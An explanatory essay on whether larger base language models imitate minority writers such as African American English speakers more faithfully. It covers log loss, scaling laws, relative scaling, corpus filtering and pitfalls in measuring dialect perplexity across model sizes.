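# Do larger base models imitate rare and minority writers more faithfully?

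## Base models, model size and minority writers

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of existing text. Its training data, often trillions of words from web pages, books, code and forum threads, was written by a great many people, so the model can continue a document in many different voices. Larger models predict text better on average, but that average mostly reflects the people who wrote most of the text. It doesn't establish whether larger models are also better at imitating people who wrote very little of it, such as speakers of a dialect, holders of an unpopular opinion or authors with odd habits. This matters to social scientists, some of whom now use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents.

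### What a base model does

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it, often billions of them) to make the token that the human writer used there more probable. This lowers the log loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the real next token. The loss never reaches zero, because people are not fully predictable. With base-2 logarithms, log loss is measured in bits, so a model that assigned every real token a probability of one half would have a loss of one bit per token, and at one quarter the loss would be two bits.

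To produce text, software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. Given half a forum post, a base model writes a plausible second half, usually with the same spelling and tone. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's chatbot. The model continued a story in which Linda wants a job reference from her ex-colleague David, who secretly wants the same job. In the continuation, David gives her a lukewarm reference. The paper argues that predicting this well requires some model of what David wants, and that predicting a forum thread requires simulating the participants' goals and writing styles. A base model needs no instruction to imitate a writer, and its only evidence about who is writing is the text so far.

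The chatbots that most people use have gone through a later stage, post-training, in which developers optimise the model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and reinforce the helpful, accurate replies. Marks and colleagues describe this as refining one of the many characters the model can simulate. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emulate or Estimate?* that this narrows the range of voices, so base models allow a cleaner test of how size affects imitation. They also point out that companies do not release the base versions of their frontier models, so public tests are limited to models much weaker than the strongest systems.

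### Why log loss rewards coverage

The logarithm makes log loss harsh on a model that all but rules out something people do write. Take an invented case. After the words "on Sundays they", 99 writers in 100 continue with "are" and one continues with "be", as in "on Sundays they be working". That "be" is a feature of African American English (AAE), the rule-governed variety of English used by many African Americans, and it marks something that happens habitually. Four models give "be" different probabilities and put the rest on "are":

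| Probability given to "be" | Loss on an "are" writer (bits) | Loss on the "be" writer (bits) | Average loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0145 | 6.6 | 0.081 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 13.3 | 0.133 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 19.9 | 0.199 |
| 0 | 0 | infinite | infinite |

If a model lowers the probability it gives the minority writer from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, its loss falls by about 1.4 bits in total over the 99 majority writers and rises by 6.6 bits on the remaining one. Its average loss is lowest when the probability matches the true frequency.

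*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this. It measures coverage by the share of real text that is at least N times more likely in reality than under the model, for a chosen factor N. Coverage is good when this share is small. Each text whose probability the model underestimates by a factor of N adds log N to the model's loss relative to the true distribution, so a model that does this often cannot be the one that fits the training data best. The paper uses this to prove that coverage can improve faster than log loss as training data grows.

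Their simplest case also shows a limit that matters for minority writers. If an outcome has probability p and the training set holds fewer than about 1/p examples, there is a fair chance that the outcome never appears in training. The best-fitting model then gives it zero probability, which makes the model's expected loss infinite. With p at 1 in 100 and 100 examples, the chance of this is 37%. Real language models never output an exact zero, but they can come close. Coverage still looks fine, because the missing outcome is a very small share of all text. A model can therefore meet a guarantee about the share of text it covers and still fail completely on a group whose own share is smaller than the guarantee's tolerance.

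A model can also cover a dialect but fail to imitate its speakers because it ignores who is writing. The model in the table's top row gives "be" a probability of 1 in 100 for every writer, which matches the population average but is wrong for each individual. To imitate writers faithfully, a model must give "be" a high probability once earlier sentences have revealed that the writer speaks AAE, and a low one otherwise. Log loss rewards this. If "be" always came from AAE speakers and "are" from everyone else, a model that could tell the two groups apart perfectly would reduce the average loss from 0.081 bits to zero. But the size of the reward depends on how much AAE text there is.

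### What "larger" can mean

"Larger" can refer to parameters, training tokens or compute, which is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) in a training run. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) labels these N, D and C. A common approximation is C ≈ 6 × N × D. With 10^20 FLOPs, a model with one billion parameters can therefore train on about 17 billion tokens, and a model with two billion parameters on about 8 billion.

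For minority writers, adding training tokens is a different change from adding parameters. If a dialect makes up 0.1% of the tokens, ten billion training tokens include ten million tokens of dialect, and a trillion include a billion. Adding parameters without adding tokens gives the model more room to store what is in the text, but no more dialect to learn from. A comparison between a small model and a large one trained on ten times as much text cannot separate these effects. If the developer also changed the mix of sources, that change may explain the result instead.

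Compute-matched, or IsoFLOP, training addresses part of the problem. The experimenter fixes a compute budget and uses it to train each of several models, from small ones that read many tokens to large ones that read few. Loss is high at both ends of this range, and the low point between them is the best loss achievable with that budget. Repeating this at larger budgets shows how the best loss falls with compute. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the best split increases parameters and tokens in proportion, as *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 85 models this way, with one architecture and budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs, then repeated this on two more corpora, for 255 models in all.

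This design isolates the effect of compute. The best model at a bigger budget generally has more parameters and was also trained on more tokens, so the comparison does not show which of the two improved results for a dialect. Separating them requires comparing models of different sizes trained on the same text. The design is also expensive to extend to large models. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) reused 85 of these models, which run from 0.2 to 12 billion parameters. To reach 70 billion, it added 35 open-weight base models (ones anyone can download) from seven families. Those families differ in their training recipes, some of which include synthetic text, so a difference between two of these models may come from data and have little to do with size.

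### Three kinds of minority writer

Minority writers are people whose dialect, opinions or style makes up a small share of the training text, whatever their share of the population. They pose rather different problems for a model.

Dialect speakers differ from the majority in grammar and vocabulary, whatever the topic. Speakers of the same dialect follow shared rules, so what a model learns from one helps it imitate the others.

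People with minority opinions may write standard English and be unusual only in what they say. A single text can't show whether a model has those opinions right, because the model has to match how often people in a group give each answer. Researchers also have to define the group. Using the World Values Survey, Ziems and colleagues defined each group by a combination of country, sex, age, education, class, religiosity and rural or urban residence, and required at least 30 responses from the group to each question.

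A single author can be seen as the smallest possible minority, but a famous one may have a lot of text in the training data. Marks and colleagues use Barack Obama's speeches as an example of writing that a base model can continue only if it has a model of him. An obscure author may have no text in the training data, so the model has only the sample in the prompt. A test on obscure authors therefore mostly measures how well a model picks up a style from the prompt, whereas a dialect test depends more on what the model learned in training.

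People belong to several of these categories at once, and a model that imitates one well may not imitate the others. For example, it could write convincing dialect but express the majority's opinions in it.

### Rare in the text, common in the population

African American English (AAE) is a well-documented case of a variety with many speakers and very little training text. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran an automatic dialect classifier over 12 open pretraining corpora and found AAE, which they call African American Language, in 0.007% to 0.18% of documents. About 10% of Americans speak it, so even the highest figure is less than a fiftieth of the share of speakers. This comparison is only a rough measure of the shortfall, because documents and speakers are different units and plenty of web text comes from outside the United States.

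The count is uncertain and may well be too high. The classifier was trained on Twitter posts and reacts to surface cues such as rappers' names. Three native speakers of AAE checked 1,054 texts from C4, a widely used collection of cleaned web pages. They found AAE features in 45% of the texts that the classifier rated 50% to 60% likely to be AAE, but in only 23% of those it rated above 90%. The classifier can also miss AAE passages in documents written mostly in Standard American English (SAE), the variety taught in US schools and dominant on the web, which would lower the count.

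Much of the AAE in C4 is poor evidence of how its speakers write. The annotators judged 51% of the C4 texts with AAE features unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of these looked machine-written to them, and others came from corporate social media accounts using the dialect to sell things or from forum posters exaggerating it. About 12% of the documents in C4's AAE subset share a run of eight tokens with hip hop lyrics, which are real AAE but not everyday prose. This complicates any claim about size, because a larger model that fits such text more closely may only be getting better at reproducing imitations of AAE. A sound test needs text from known speakers rather than text a classifier picked out of the corpus.

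Part of the shortage arises after collection, when developers clean raw web text with automatic filters for language, toxicity and "quality". Deas and colleagues ran 16 such filters on AAE and SAE web pages, and 13 were more likely to remove the AAE. Comparing their counts for C4 with and without one filter, a list of banned words, shows that the list removed about 8% of all documents and 37% of those the classifier had marked as AAE. Sentences that omit a form of "to be" ("he running") were the most frequent AAE feature before this filter and far less prominent after it. Filters are probably not the main cause of the shortage, though. Most of the 16 were more likely to keep transcripts of natural AAE conversation than tweets or lyrics, but few such transcripts are online, and Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more.

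### Two expectations about size

One argument for expecting larger models to imitate minority writers better is that a small model has room only for very common patterns. A larger model has already learned those, and much of the loss it can still remove is on rarer ones. There is good evidence of this for single words, much of it from research on reading. Psycholinguists use surprisal, a model's log loss on a word, to predict how long readers spend on that word. *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* (2024) reports that larger models predict rare words more accurately, partly because they make effective use of more of the preceding text. According to *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026), surprisal from stronger models is so low for low-frequency nouns and adjectives that it underestimates how long people take to read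 them. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) adds that surprisal follows word frequency less closely as models grow.

The word-level findings make it plausible that larger models imitate minority writers more faithfully, but they don't test it, because rare words are not what distinguishes minority writers. "Photosynthesis" is an uncommon word that majority writers use in the standard way, while the habitual "be" of AAE is an uncommon use of one of the most common words in English.

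The rival expectation, that larger models mainly get better at common patterns, follows from averaging the loss over all tokens. If AAE makes up 0.1% of tokens, an improvement of one bit per token on AAE lowers the overall loss by 0.001 bits. An improvement of 0.002 bits per token on everything else lowers it by about twice as much, so if a model has capacity for only one of them, training favours the second. *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* (2023) raises the broader concern that a metric for a whole population may not reflect quality for each group within it, and that groups may differ over which metric is right. Held and colleagues ask whether models become more specialised in well-represented topics, and measure this by relative scaling, the change in the ratio of one group's loss to another's as scale grows.

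*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) proposes that a model with limited capacity learns whatever reduces its loss most per unit of capacity, as in a knapsack problem. Under this theory, a model doesn't learn a small, fact-dense dataset mixed into ordinary web text until either the model's size or the dataset's share of the mix passes a threshold. Learning then starts quite suddenly, and larger models need a smaller share. If dialects behaved like this, both expectations could be right at different sizes, and researchers who tested only models below the threshold would wrongly conclude that size makes no difference for minority writers.

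Dialects may not behave like this. A model has to store unrelated facts more or less one by one, but AAE shares most of its vocabulary and grammar with SAE, so learning it may take only modest extra capacity and happen gradually. Obscure individual authors make up almost none of the training text at any scale, so a larger model can imitate them better only by making better use of the sample in the prompt.

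## Deciding what "more faithful" means

The same models can support both expectations about size, because "more faithful" has several meanings. A tester must first decide how to compare the minority's gain with the majority's, whether to give the model some of the writer's text beforehand, and whether to have it predict text, write text or answer questions.

### Absolute or relative gain

A falling loss on minority text is an improvement in the plainest sense, but it leaves open whether the minority is keeping up. For that, Held and colleagues use a relative scaling law. It starts from the usual finding that error falls as a power of scale:

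E(F) = αF^−β

F is the scale of the training run (they use compute), α is the error at F = 1, and β is the rate of improvement. Dividing the minority's law by the majority's gives

G(F) = γF^Δβ

G(F) is the ratio of the minority's loss to the majority's at scale F, and γ is that ratio at F = 1. Δβ is the majority's β minus the minority's. When Δβ is negative, the minority's loss improves faster and the ratio falls as F grows. When Δβ is positive, the ratio rises, and when it is zero, the ratio stays constant.

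Suppose a model's loss is 1.00 bits per byte on majority text and 1.30 on minority text. (Bits per byte is log loss divided by the text's length in bytes, which lets us compare models with different tokenizers.) Let β be 0.05 for the majority and 0.04 for the minority, and set the starting compute to F = 1. With 100 times the compute, the majority's loss is 1.00 × 100^−0.05, or 0.79, and the minority's is 1.30 × 100^−0.04, or 1.08.

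| | Starting compute | 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Majority loss (bits per byte) | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Minority loss (bits per byte) | 1.30 | 1.08 |
| Absolute gap | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Ratio | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| Further compute needed to bring minority loss down to the majority's current level | about 700 times | about 2,200 times |

The minority gained slightly more in bits but less in percentage terms (17% against 21%). A tester could therefore truthfully report either that scale is closing the gap or that the minority is falling behind. The last row supports the second conclusion, because the minority's lag, measured in compute, has tripled.

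Held and colleagues prefer the ratio because a small absolute gap in loss can still matter a lot for how useful a large model is. They interpret the slope only if its sign is significant at the 5% level in a bootstrap test, which refits the law on resampled data. They also warn that estimates become unstable if the range of scales is too narrow or the losses don't follow a power law.

The ratio can also mislead, because it includes a floor in each group's loss that no model can remove. Suppose the floor is 0.50 bits for the majority and 0.80 for the minority, and each group starts with another 0.50 bits of removable loss. A larger model that halves the removable loss for both groups lowers their totals from 1.00 and 1.30 to 0.75 and 1.05. The ratio rises from 1.30 to 1.40, although the model has improved equally at imitating both groups. Strictly, imitation error is only the loss above the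 floor (the KL divergence between the writers' distribution and the model's), but nobody knows the floor for real text. Testers should therefore publish both losses along with the ratio, and be wary of a small rise in the ratio when the minority's text may simply be harder to predict.

### Unprompted or in context

If 2% of a base model's training text is in a dialect, about 2% of what it writes without a prompt should be too. A thousand samples would then contain about 20 dialect documents, give or take four or five, so a tester could easily miss a modest change between two model sizes. At 0.007%, the lowest share of AAE that Deas and colleagues found in any corpus, a thousand samples would usually contain none. The tester also has to choose a target, because a model that matches AAE's share of the training text will still produce far less of it than the number of speakers would suggest.

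When the model has some of the writer's text in context, its faithfulness depends on how well it uses that evidence. Suppose minority writers supply 2% of the text and each dialect marker is 20 times more likely to appear in their writing than in anyone else's. Before any marker appears, the odds that the writer belongs to the minority are 2 to 98. Each marker multiplies the odds by 20, so after two they are 800 to 98, a probability of about 89%. A model that multiplies the odds by only 5 for each marker reaches 50 to 98, or about 34%.

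| Markers read | Probability with a ratio of 20 | Probability with a ratio of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 29% | 9% |
| 2 | 89% | 34% |
| 3 | 99% | 72% |

This increases the weaker reader's loss even if its model of the dialect is perfect. Suppose the next marker has a probability of 20% for a minority writer and 1% for anyone else. After two markers, the better reader assigns the next one a probability of about 18% and the weaker reader about 7%, so the weaker reader's loss is 1.3 bits higher each time that marker appears.

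A larger model could do better on dialect text by recognising the writer sooner, even if it has learned no more about the dialect. Varying the length of the sample helps to distinguish faster recognition from better knowledge of the dialect. If the larger model does better after two dialect markers but no better after ten, the smaller one is slower to recognise the writer. If the larger model still does better after ten, the smaller one has probably learned less of the dialect.

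The 89% figure depends on treating markers as independent evidence, but real markers often aren't independent. Someone quoting a song lyric may produce five in one line. A model that gives the later ones less weight may be right to do so, so a tester can't assume that faster recognition is always better.

### Prediction, generation or stated opinion

A prediction test measures log loss on text that minority writers wrote. In a generation test, the model writes text, and people or software judge it. An opinion test compares the model's answers to survey questions with a group's answers. A model can pass any one of these tests and fail the others.

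Low loss on dialect text doesn't guarantee convincing dialect, because most of the words in such text are ordinary. Suppose one token in 50 is a dialect marker, and a larger model lowers the loss by 0.1 bits on each of the other 49 but gives the marker one-eighth the probability, which adds 3 bits. The total loss over the 50 tokens still falls by 1.9 bits, so the larger model scores better on dialect text even though it is less likely to write dialect. Reporting the loss on markers separately would show this.

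Generation is also harder than prediction in one respect, because the model has to continue from its own words, whereas a prediction test supplies the writer's real words at every step. One lapse into standard English then becomes evidence that the writer isn't a dialect speaker, which makes further lapses more likely. The sampling method also matters. In the example above, even the better reader gives the next marker only an 18% chance, so software that always picks the most probable token will omit the marker whenever a standard alternative is more likely.

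Conversely, a model that produces only one stock version of a dialect may satisfy a judge who sees a few samples, yet give a very low probability to most of what the dialect's speakers write. Some tests therefore check whether a model's text is as varied as human text, a property called entropy calibration.

Opinion tests measure yet another ability. A model may predict posts on a forum for an unpopular cause very well because the thread shows what kind of person is writing. The same model may give the majority's answer to a bare survey question, which contains almost no such evidence. Another model may have been trained on published poll results and so get a group's percentages right without being able to write like any of its members.

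### What learning in order of frequency predicts

Some theories of why loss falls so smoothly with size have consequences for rare patterns. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a model learns discrete pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, starting with those that are useful most often. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a model twice the size learns twice as many. They assume that the k-th quantum helps with a share of predictions proportional to 1/k^(a+1), for some constant a. Adding up the loss from the quanta that a model hasn't learned then gives a removable loss proportional to 1/n^a, where n is the number it has learned. In this theory, the smooth power law is the sum of many small drops in loss, one for each quantum learned.

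Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial dataset of 500 small logic tasks whose frequencies followed such a law. Each network either solved a given task or didn't. Larger networks solved more tasks, roughly from most to least frequent, and the average loss fell smoothly. The pattern was less clear in Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same text at different sizes. The loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at one size, but on most it fell gradually over several. They take this to mean that predicting most tokens draws on many quanta at once.

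The theory implies that a minority with a small share of the training text will lag behind the majority, but that its small share alone won't make it fall further behind indefinitely as models grow. Suppose 1% of the text comes from a minority whose patterns are entirely its own but have the same spread of frequencies as the majority's. Each minority pattern is then about 100 times rarer in training than its majority counterpart. With a = 0.083, the value Michaud and colleagues measured for Pythia, a model needs about 70 times as many parameters to learn it (100^(1/1.083)). While models are too small to learn the minority's patterns, growth improves them only on the majority, so the ratio of minority to majority loss rises. Beyond that point, the number of patterns learned grows by the same proportion for both groups, and the ratio of removable losses settles at about 1.4. A lasting trend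 in the ratio would need another cause, such as one group having a longer tail of rare patterns. Real dialects share most of their patterns with the standard variety, so the true ratio should be well below 1.4.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) offers an alternative "Domino" model, in which the number of skills learned grows in direct proportion to training steps. The paper finds that this model matches published results for training steps somewhat better than the quantization model does, but that neither fully describes scaling.

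Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, explains why models might learn patterns in order of frequency, and when they might not. Brill treats a dataset as clusters of examples that call for the same behaviour. When the clusters are separate, the best use of limited capacity is to model the largest first and move on to the next as returns diminish. But if enough examples are connected, one giant cluster dominates, and the model gradually refines a single function instead. A model would therefore learn a dialect that forms its own cluster only after larger clusters, but could improve at a dialect connected to other varieties of English as it improves at everything else. Brill's experiments used only small simulated datasets, so which case fits English is an open question.

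The threshold described in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* can be hard to cross. In its experiments, invented biographies made up 20% of the training tokens of a model with 70 million parameters. The model had learned almost none of them even after seeing each about 3,000 times. Longer training didn't help, but keeping only a random subset of the biographies did, because each remaining fact then came up more often. That result is encouraging for dialects, because a dialect has a modest number of rules that its speakers use constantly.

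### Data from the group and data from everyone

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, start from the amount of training data instead of the size of the model. They propose that the loss on group g is approximately

σ²·n_g^−p + τ²·n^−q + δ

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the number from everyone. The constants σ² and τ² set how much each kind of data matters to the group, p and q set how quickly it helps, and δ is the error that more data can't remove. τ is zero if a developer trains a separate model for each group, because other groups' data is then irrelevant, and σ is zero if group membership makes no difference to the task. For dialects, both should be above zero.

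Under the formula, a group can fall behind even when its share of the data stays the same. Suppose a minority has 1% of the data, there is no floor, p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, and the majority's loss starts at 1.00, half from each term. The minority's own-data term is larger by a factor of 100^0.1, or 1.58, so its total loss starts at 1.29. With 100 times as much data, the losses fall to 0.51 for the majority and 0.70 for the minority, and the ratio between them rises from 1.29 to 1.36. The ratio rises because the shared-data term shrinks faster than the own-data term, so more of the remaining loss comes from the term on which the minority does worse. If p were equal to q, the ratio would stay at 1.29, and if p were larger than q, it would fall.

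Rolf and colleagues also derive which mix of data gives the lowest average loss over the whole population. If the groups differ only in size, small groups should make up a larger share of the training data than of the population. With p = 0.5, a group that makes up 2% of the population should supply about 7% of the data, because a group's first examples reduce its loss the most. This partly answers the worry that averaging favours the majority. It may do so once the data is fixed, but someone choosing the data to minimise the same average would add minority text.

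None of this evidence comes from language models. Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets, including photographs, skin lesions and book reviews, using image classifiers and simpler statistical methods. In the photographs, almost all of the improvement came from the group's own data. In the book reviews, data from other groups also helped. The fitted curves followed the overall trends, but the constants were unstable. They used small pilot samples of book reviews to estimate the best share for one genre in a larger dataset, and the estimate ranged from almost zero to 82% over ten random draws. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) reports that a group's share of the training data sometimes makes no difference to performance on that group. It tries to predict when the share will matter from how separable the groups are in the model's internal representations.

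The relative law of Held and colleagues is looser in that it doesn't require n_g, which outsiders can rarely find out. But without n_g, it can't explain a trend. A positive Δβ could reflect too little minority text, a harder dialect or a higher floor.

### Rare facts as an analogy

Researchers have studied rarity and model size most thoroughly for facts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and over 55% when there were around 10,000. To test whether the documents caused the difference, they retrained a smaller model without the relevant documents for a sample of questions.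 Its accuracy fell sharply on the questions that originally had many such documents.

Larger models were more accurate on rare facts, but accuracy rose slowly with size. Extrapolating the trend, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need over 10^18 parameters to match human accuracy on these facts. But when they gave models a paragraph containing the answer, the models did as well on rare facts as on common ones. A model that is poor at producing something rare unaided may therefore do it well when given the relevant text in context.

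Later results are more favorable to larger models. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked models for scholarly references on 24 topics and scored whether the references were real and relevant. Among 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, size and the number of published works on the topic explained 60% of the variation in scores. Larger models also recalled more obscure papers. The median correct reference had 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. In their fitted formula, making a topic ten times rarer lowers a model's score about as much as halving the model's size.

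The same formula shows that the answer can depend on whether we compare gaps or ratios. It gives climate change (about 1.2 million works) a score of 0.26 at 8 billion parameters and 0.81 at 405 billion. Preventing rural school dropout (32 works) gets 0.04 and 0.35. The absolute gap doubles, while the common topic's advantage as a ratio falls from about 6 to 2.4. This is the reverse of the earlier example with losses, where the absolute gap narrowed and the ratio rose. The largest model Smith and colleagues tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, still scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on school dropout. The study is correlational, and the count of published works is only a stand-in for training data that they couldn't inspect.

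Disputed facts come closer to minority voices. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, collected 1,094 questions on which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910, and checked whether models gave both accounts. In the Qwen3.5 family, growth from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters had these effects:

| Answer | 2 billion | 397 billion |
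|---|---|---|
| Both accounts | 1.7% | 32.3% |
| Only one account | 17.0% | 59.2% |
| Neither, or an error | 81.4% | 8.5% |

Larger models did better on both accounts, but the most common effect of size was to turn failures into one-sided answers. Even the best of 32 models, Kimi K3, gave both accounts only 52% of the time. Using a public web corpus as a proxy for training data, Pan and colleagues found that answers tended to be more one-sided when the corpus had more documents for the more common account, and more complete when it had more for the rarer one. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites related evidence that popular knowledge can suppress less popular knowledge, even though larger models know more rare facts.

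A model that gives an incomplete answer may still have learned the rest. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in two ways. In one, the model read the original passage up to the missing fact, much as in training. In the other, it answered direct questions without the passage. A fact counted as stored if the model passed the first kind of test. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from popular pages and 94.5% from obscure ones. When asked directly, it could recall 85% of the stored facts from popular pages and 63% of those from obscure ones, a much wider gap. This is probably the best evidence that a prediction test and an opinion test can give different results for the same model, and it suggests that Kandpal and colleagues' result partly reflects trouble with recall. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts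 not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while the share stored but not recalled grew.

The analogy has limits. A dialect rule may appear millions of times in a corpus even if the dialect is rare there, while a fact may appear in only ten documents. Imitating a group also requires matching a whole distribution rather than giving a single right answer. As with rare words, a model can master obscure topics without learning anything about minority writers. Finally, both Calderon et al. and Pan et al. tested chatbots, and post-training may have changed how readily those models mention a less common answer.

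### Groups that an average hides

*Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* argues against relying on averages at all. Suppose that minority writers supply 2% of the test text and a larger model's loss on them gets worse, from 1.30 to 1.43 bits per byte. This raises the average by less than 0.003, which an improvement on the majority like the one in the first example would outweigh. The paper cites multilingual models as a precedent, because their languages compete for limited capacity and those with the least text tend to suffer most. It also argues that the problem grows with scale, because larger datasets and user bases include more communities.

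Relative scaling laws address this objection's concern about hidden losses. Fitting a separate curve for each group shows whether that group is catching up with the others or falling behind with scale, and Held and colleagues found different trends for different national varieties of English. But the method works only for groups that someone has defined and collected text from, and each group's result is also an average, so there could be large differences between Lagos journalists and rural teenagers within a single figure for Nigerian English.

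Better measurement does less to address the paper's other concern, that groups may disagree about which metric is right. Relative laws still apply one metric, usually log loss, to everyone, so lower loss on dialect text counts as progress for all the dialect's speakers. But some of them may want a model that writes as they do, while others may only want it to understand them and would find the imitation offensive.

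## Measuring how well models of each size predict dialect text

Prediction tests suit dialects better than other kinds of minority writing because speakers of a dialect share rules, so a tester can pool text from many of them. The test needs only the probabilities that each model gives to that text. Choosing the text is harder, because a difference in loss should reflect the dialect and little else.

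### The procedure

The tester collects one set of texts in the dialect and another in the standard variety, matched as closely as possible in topic, genre, date and length. The tester runs each model on both sets and divides its bits per byte on the dialect by its bits per byte on the standard variety. The tester then plots the logarithm of this ratio against the logarithm of scale and fits a straight line, whose slope is Δβ in the relative scaling law.

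Say the ratio is 1.100 at 10^18 FLOPs, 1.108 at 10^19 and 1.116 at 10^20. It rises by 0.7% for each tenfold increase in compute, so Δβ is about 0.003. The slopes that researchers have found are about this small, so a test has to measure the ratio to within a few tenths of a percent. That takes a lot of text. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *Paloma*, a benchmark of 546 kinds of English text and code, found that the variance of a model's perplexity falls in inverse proportion to the size of the sample. They aimed for at least 100,000 tokens of each kind. (Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits per token, so each extra bit doubles it.)

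Because every model is scored on the same texts, an unusually difficult tweet raises the loss of all of them, which moves the whole line up but hardly changes its slope. To put an error bar on the slope, the tester should resample whole authors or documents instead of single tokens, because one author's words are not independent evidence.

The models should differ only in size. Magnusson and colleagues recommend using the same tokenizer, the same training text in the same order, and the same code for computing the loss. They also warn against comparing a half-finished training run with a finished one, because loss usually drops towards the end as the learning rate falls. Different types of model can also require different metrics. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) used perplexity to measure how familiar GPT-2 and GPT-3.5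 were with AAE, but it had to use a substitute for RoBERTa and T5, which don't assign probabilities to whole sequences in the same way. Its two sets of figures are therefore not comparable.

### Differences that have nothing to do with dialect

A tokenizer often breaks an unfamiliar spelling into more pieces. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) gives the example of "building", which is one token, and "buildin'", which is three. Suppose a model's loss is 4 bits on "building", and 4, 1 and 1 bits on the three pieces of "buildin'". Loss per token is then 4 bits for the standard spelling and 2 for the dialect one, so the dialect spelling looks easier to predict. Both spellings are eight bytes long, so bits per byte ranks them correctly, at 0.50 for the standard spelling and 0.75 for the dialect one. Magnusson and colleagues consider bits per byte only a partial solution and prefer to give all the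 models the same vocabulary.

Bits per byte is also biased against dialects that leave out predictable words. AAE speakers can say "She at work now" where SAE has "She is at work now". The word "is" adds almost nothing to a model's loss, so both sentences might have a total loss of 18 bits. That is 1.00 bits per byte for the 18-byte SAE sentence and 1.20 for the 15-byte AAE sentence. Testers with matched sentences should therefore also compare total bits per sentence.

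Differences in topic can create an apparent trend across model sizes as well as an apparent gap between dialects. When Held and colleagues tested models trained on one corpus on exam questions, the loss on humanities questions went from 29% higher than the loss on science and engineering questions to within 5% of it as scale increased. If a dialect sample contained more text on a subject like the humanities, the dialect would appear to catch up because of its topic, not its grammar. Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi (2024), in *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others*, controlled for topic by building every sample from 250 tweets, one for each of 250 common words such as "money" and "family".

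Parallel text controls topic more tightly, because each sentence appears in both varieties, but a person or a program has to write one of the versions. People can rewrite AAE tweets in SAE. A program called Multi-VALUE applies grammatical rules to turn SAE into AAE, but the result is text that no speaker wrote and that overuses rare features. The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of text. Across a mix of base and post-trained models, Yang found that the median perplexity of AAE was 3.1 times that of SAE on rule-generated text, 2.9 times on tweets and 1.65 times on reasoning questions.

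Spelling is a particular problem in TwitterAAE, a corpus of US tweets that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor published in 2016 and that most early tests used. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) explains that a tweet goes into the AAE-aligned set if a statistical model puts the probability that its author is African American above 80%, based on the census area where the author posted and the words of the tweet. One example reads "IMA PAY OOMFS FONE BILL ,JUS KUZ I WANNA TALK TO HER". Capitals and respellings like these would raise a model's loss in any dialect. Because the estimate depends partly on the words, the set also overrepresents the most distinctive tweets.

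To separate the effect of spelling from that of grammar, a tester can score a second copy of the text with the spelling normalised, or measure the loss on grammatical features alone. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) did something close to the second by hiding phrases in matched sentences and having models predict them. The models generally had higher perplexity on the AAE phrases, and the gap was largest for verb phrases, where habitual "be" and omitted "is" occur. Spelling is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

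Text length affects perplexity because a model predicts badly until it has some context. Magnusson and colleagues found higher perplexity on short posts from the social network Gab than on long threads from the message board 4chan, and attribute this mostly to length. In a tweet, much of the loss falls on the first few words, before the model has any evidence of dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) varies this evidence directly by measuring perplexity on AAE and SAE continuations after both AAE and SAE openings. If an AAE opening makes an AAE continuation much easier to predict, the model has detected the writer's dialect.

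Some of the test text may also be in the training data. Larger models memorise more, so if only the standard set had leaked, the gap would seem to widen with model size. Magnusson and colleagues removed every training document that shared a paragraph with their test set, but they ignored paragraphs of fewer than 13 words or symbols, so their check skipped many tweets.

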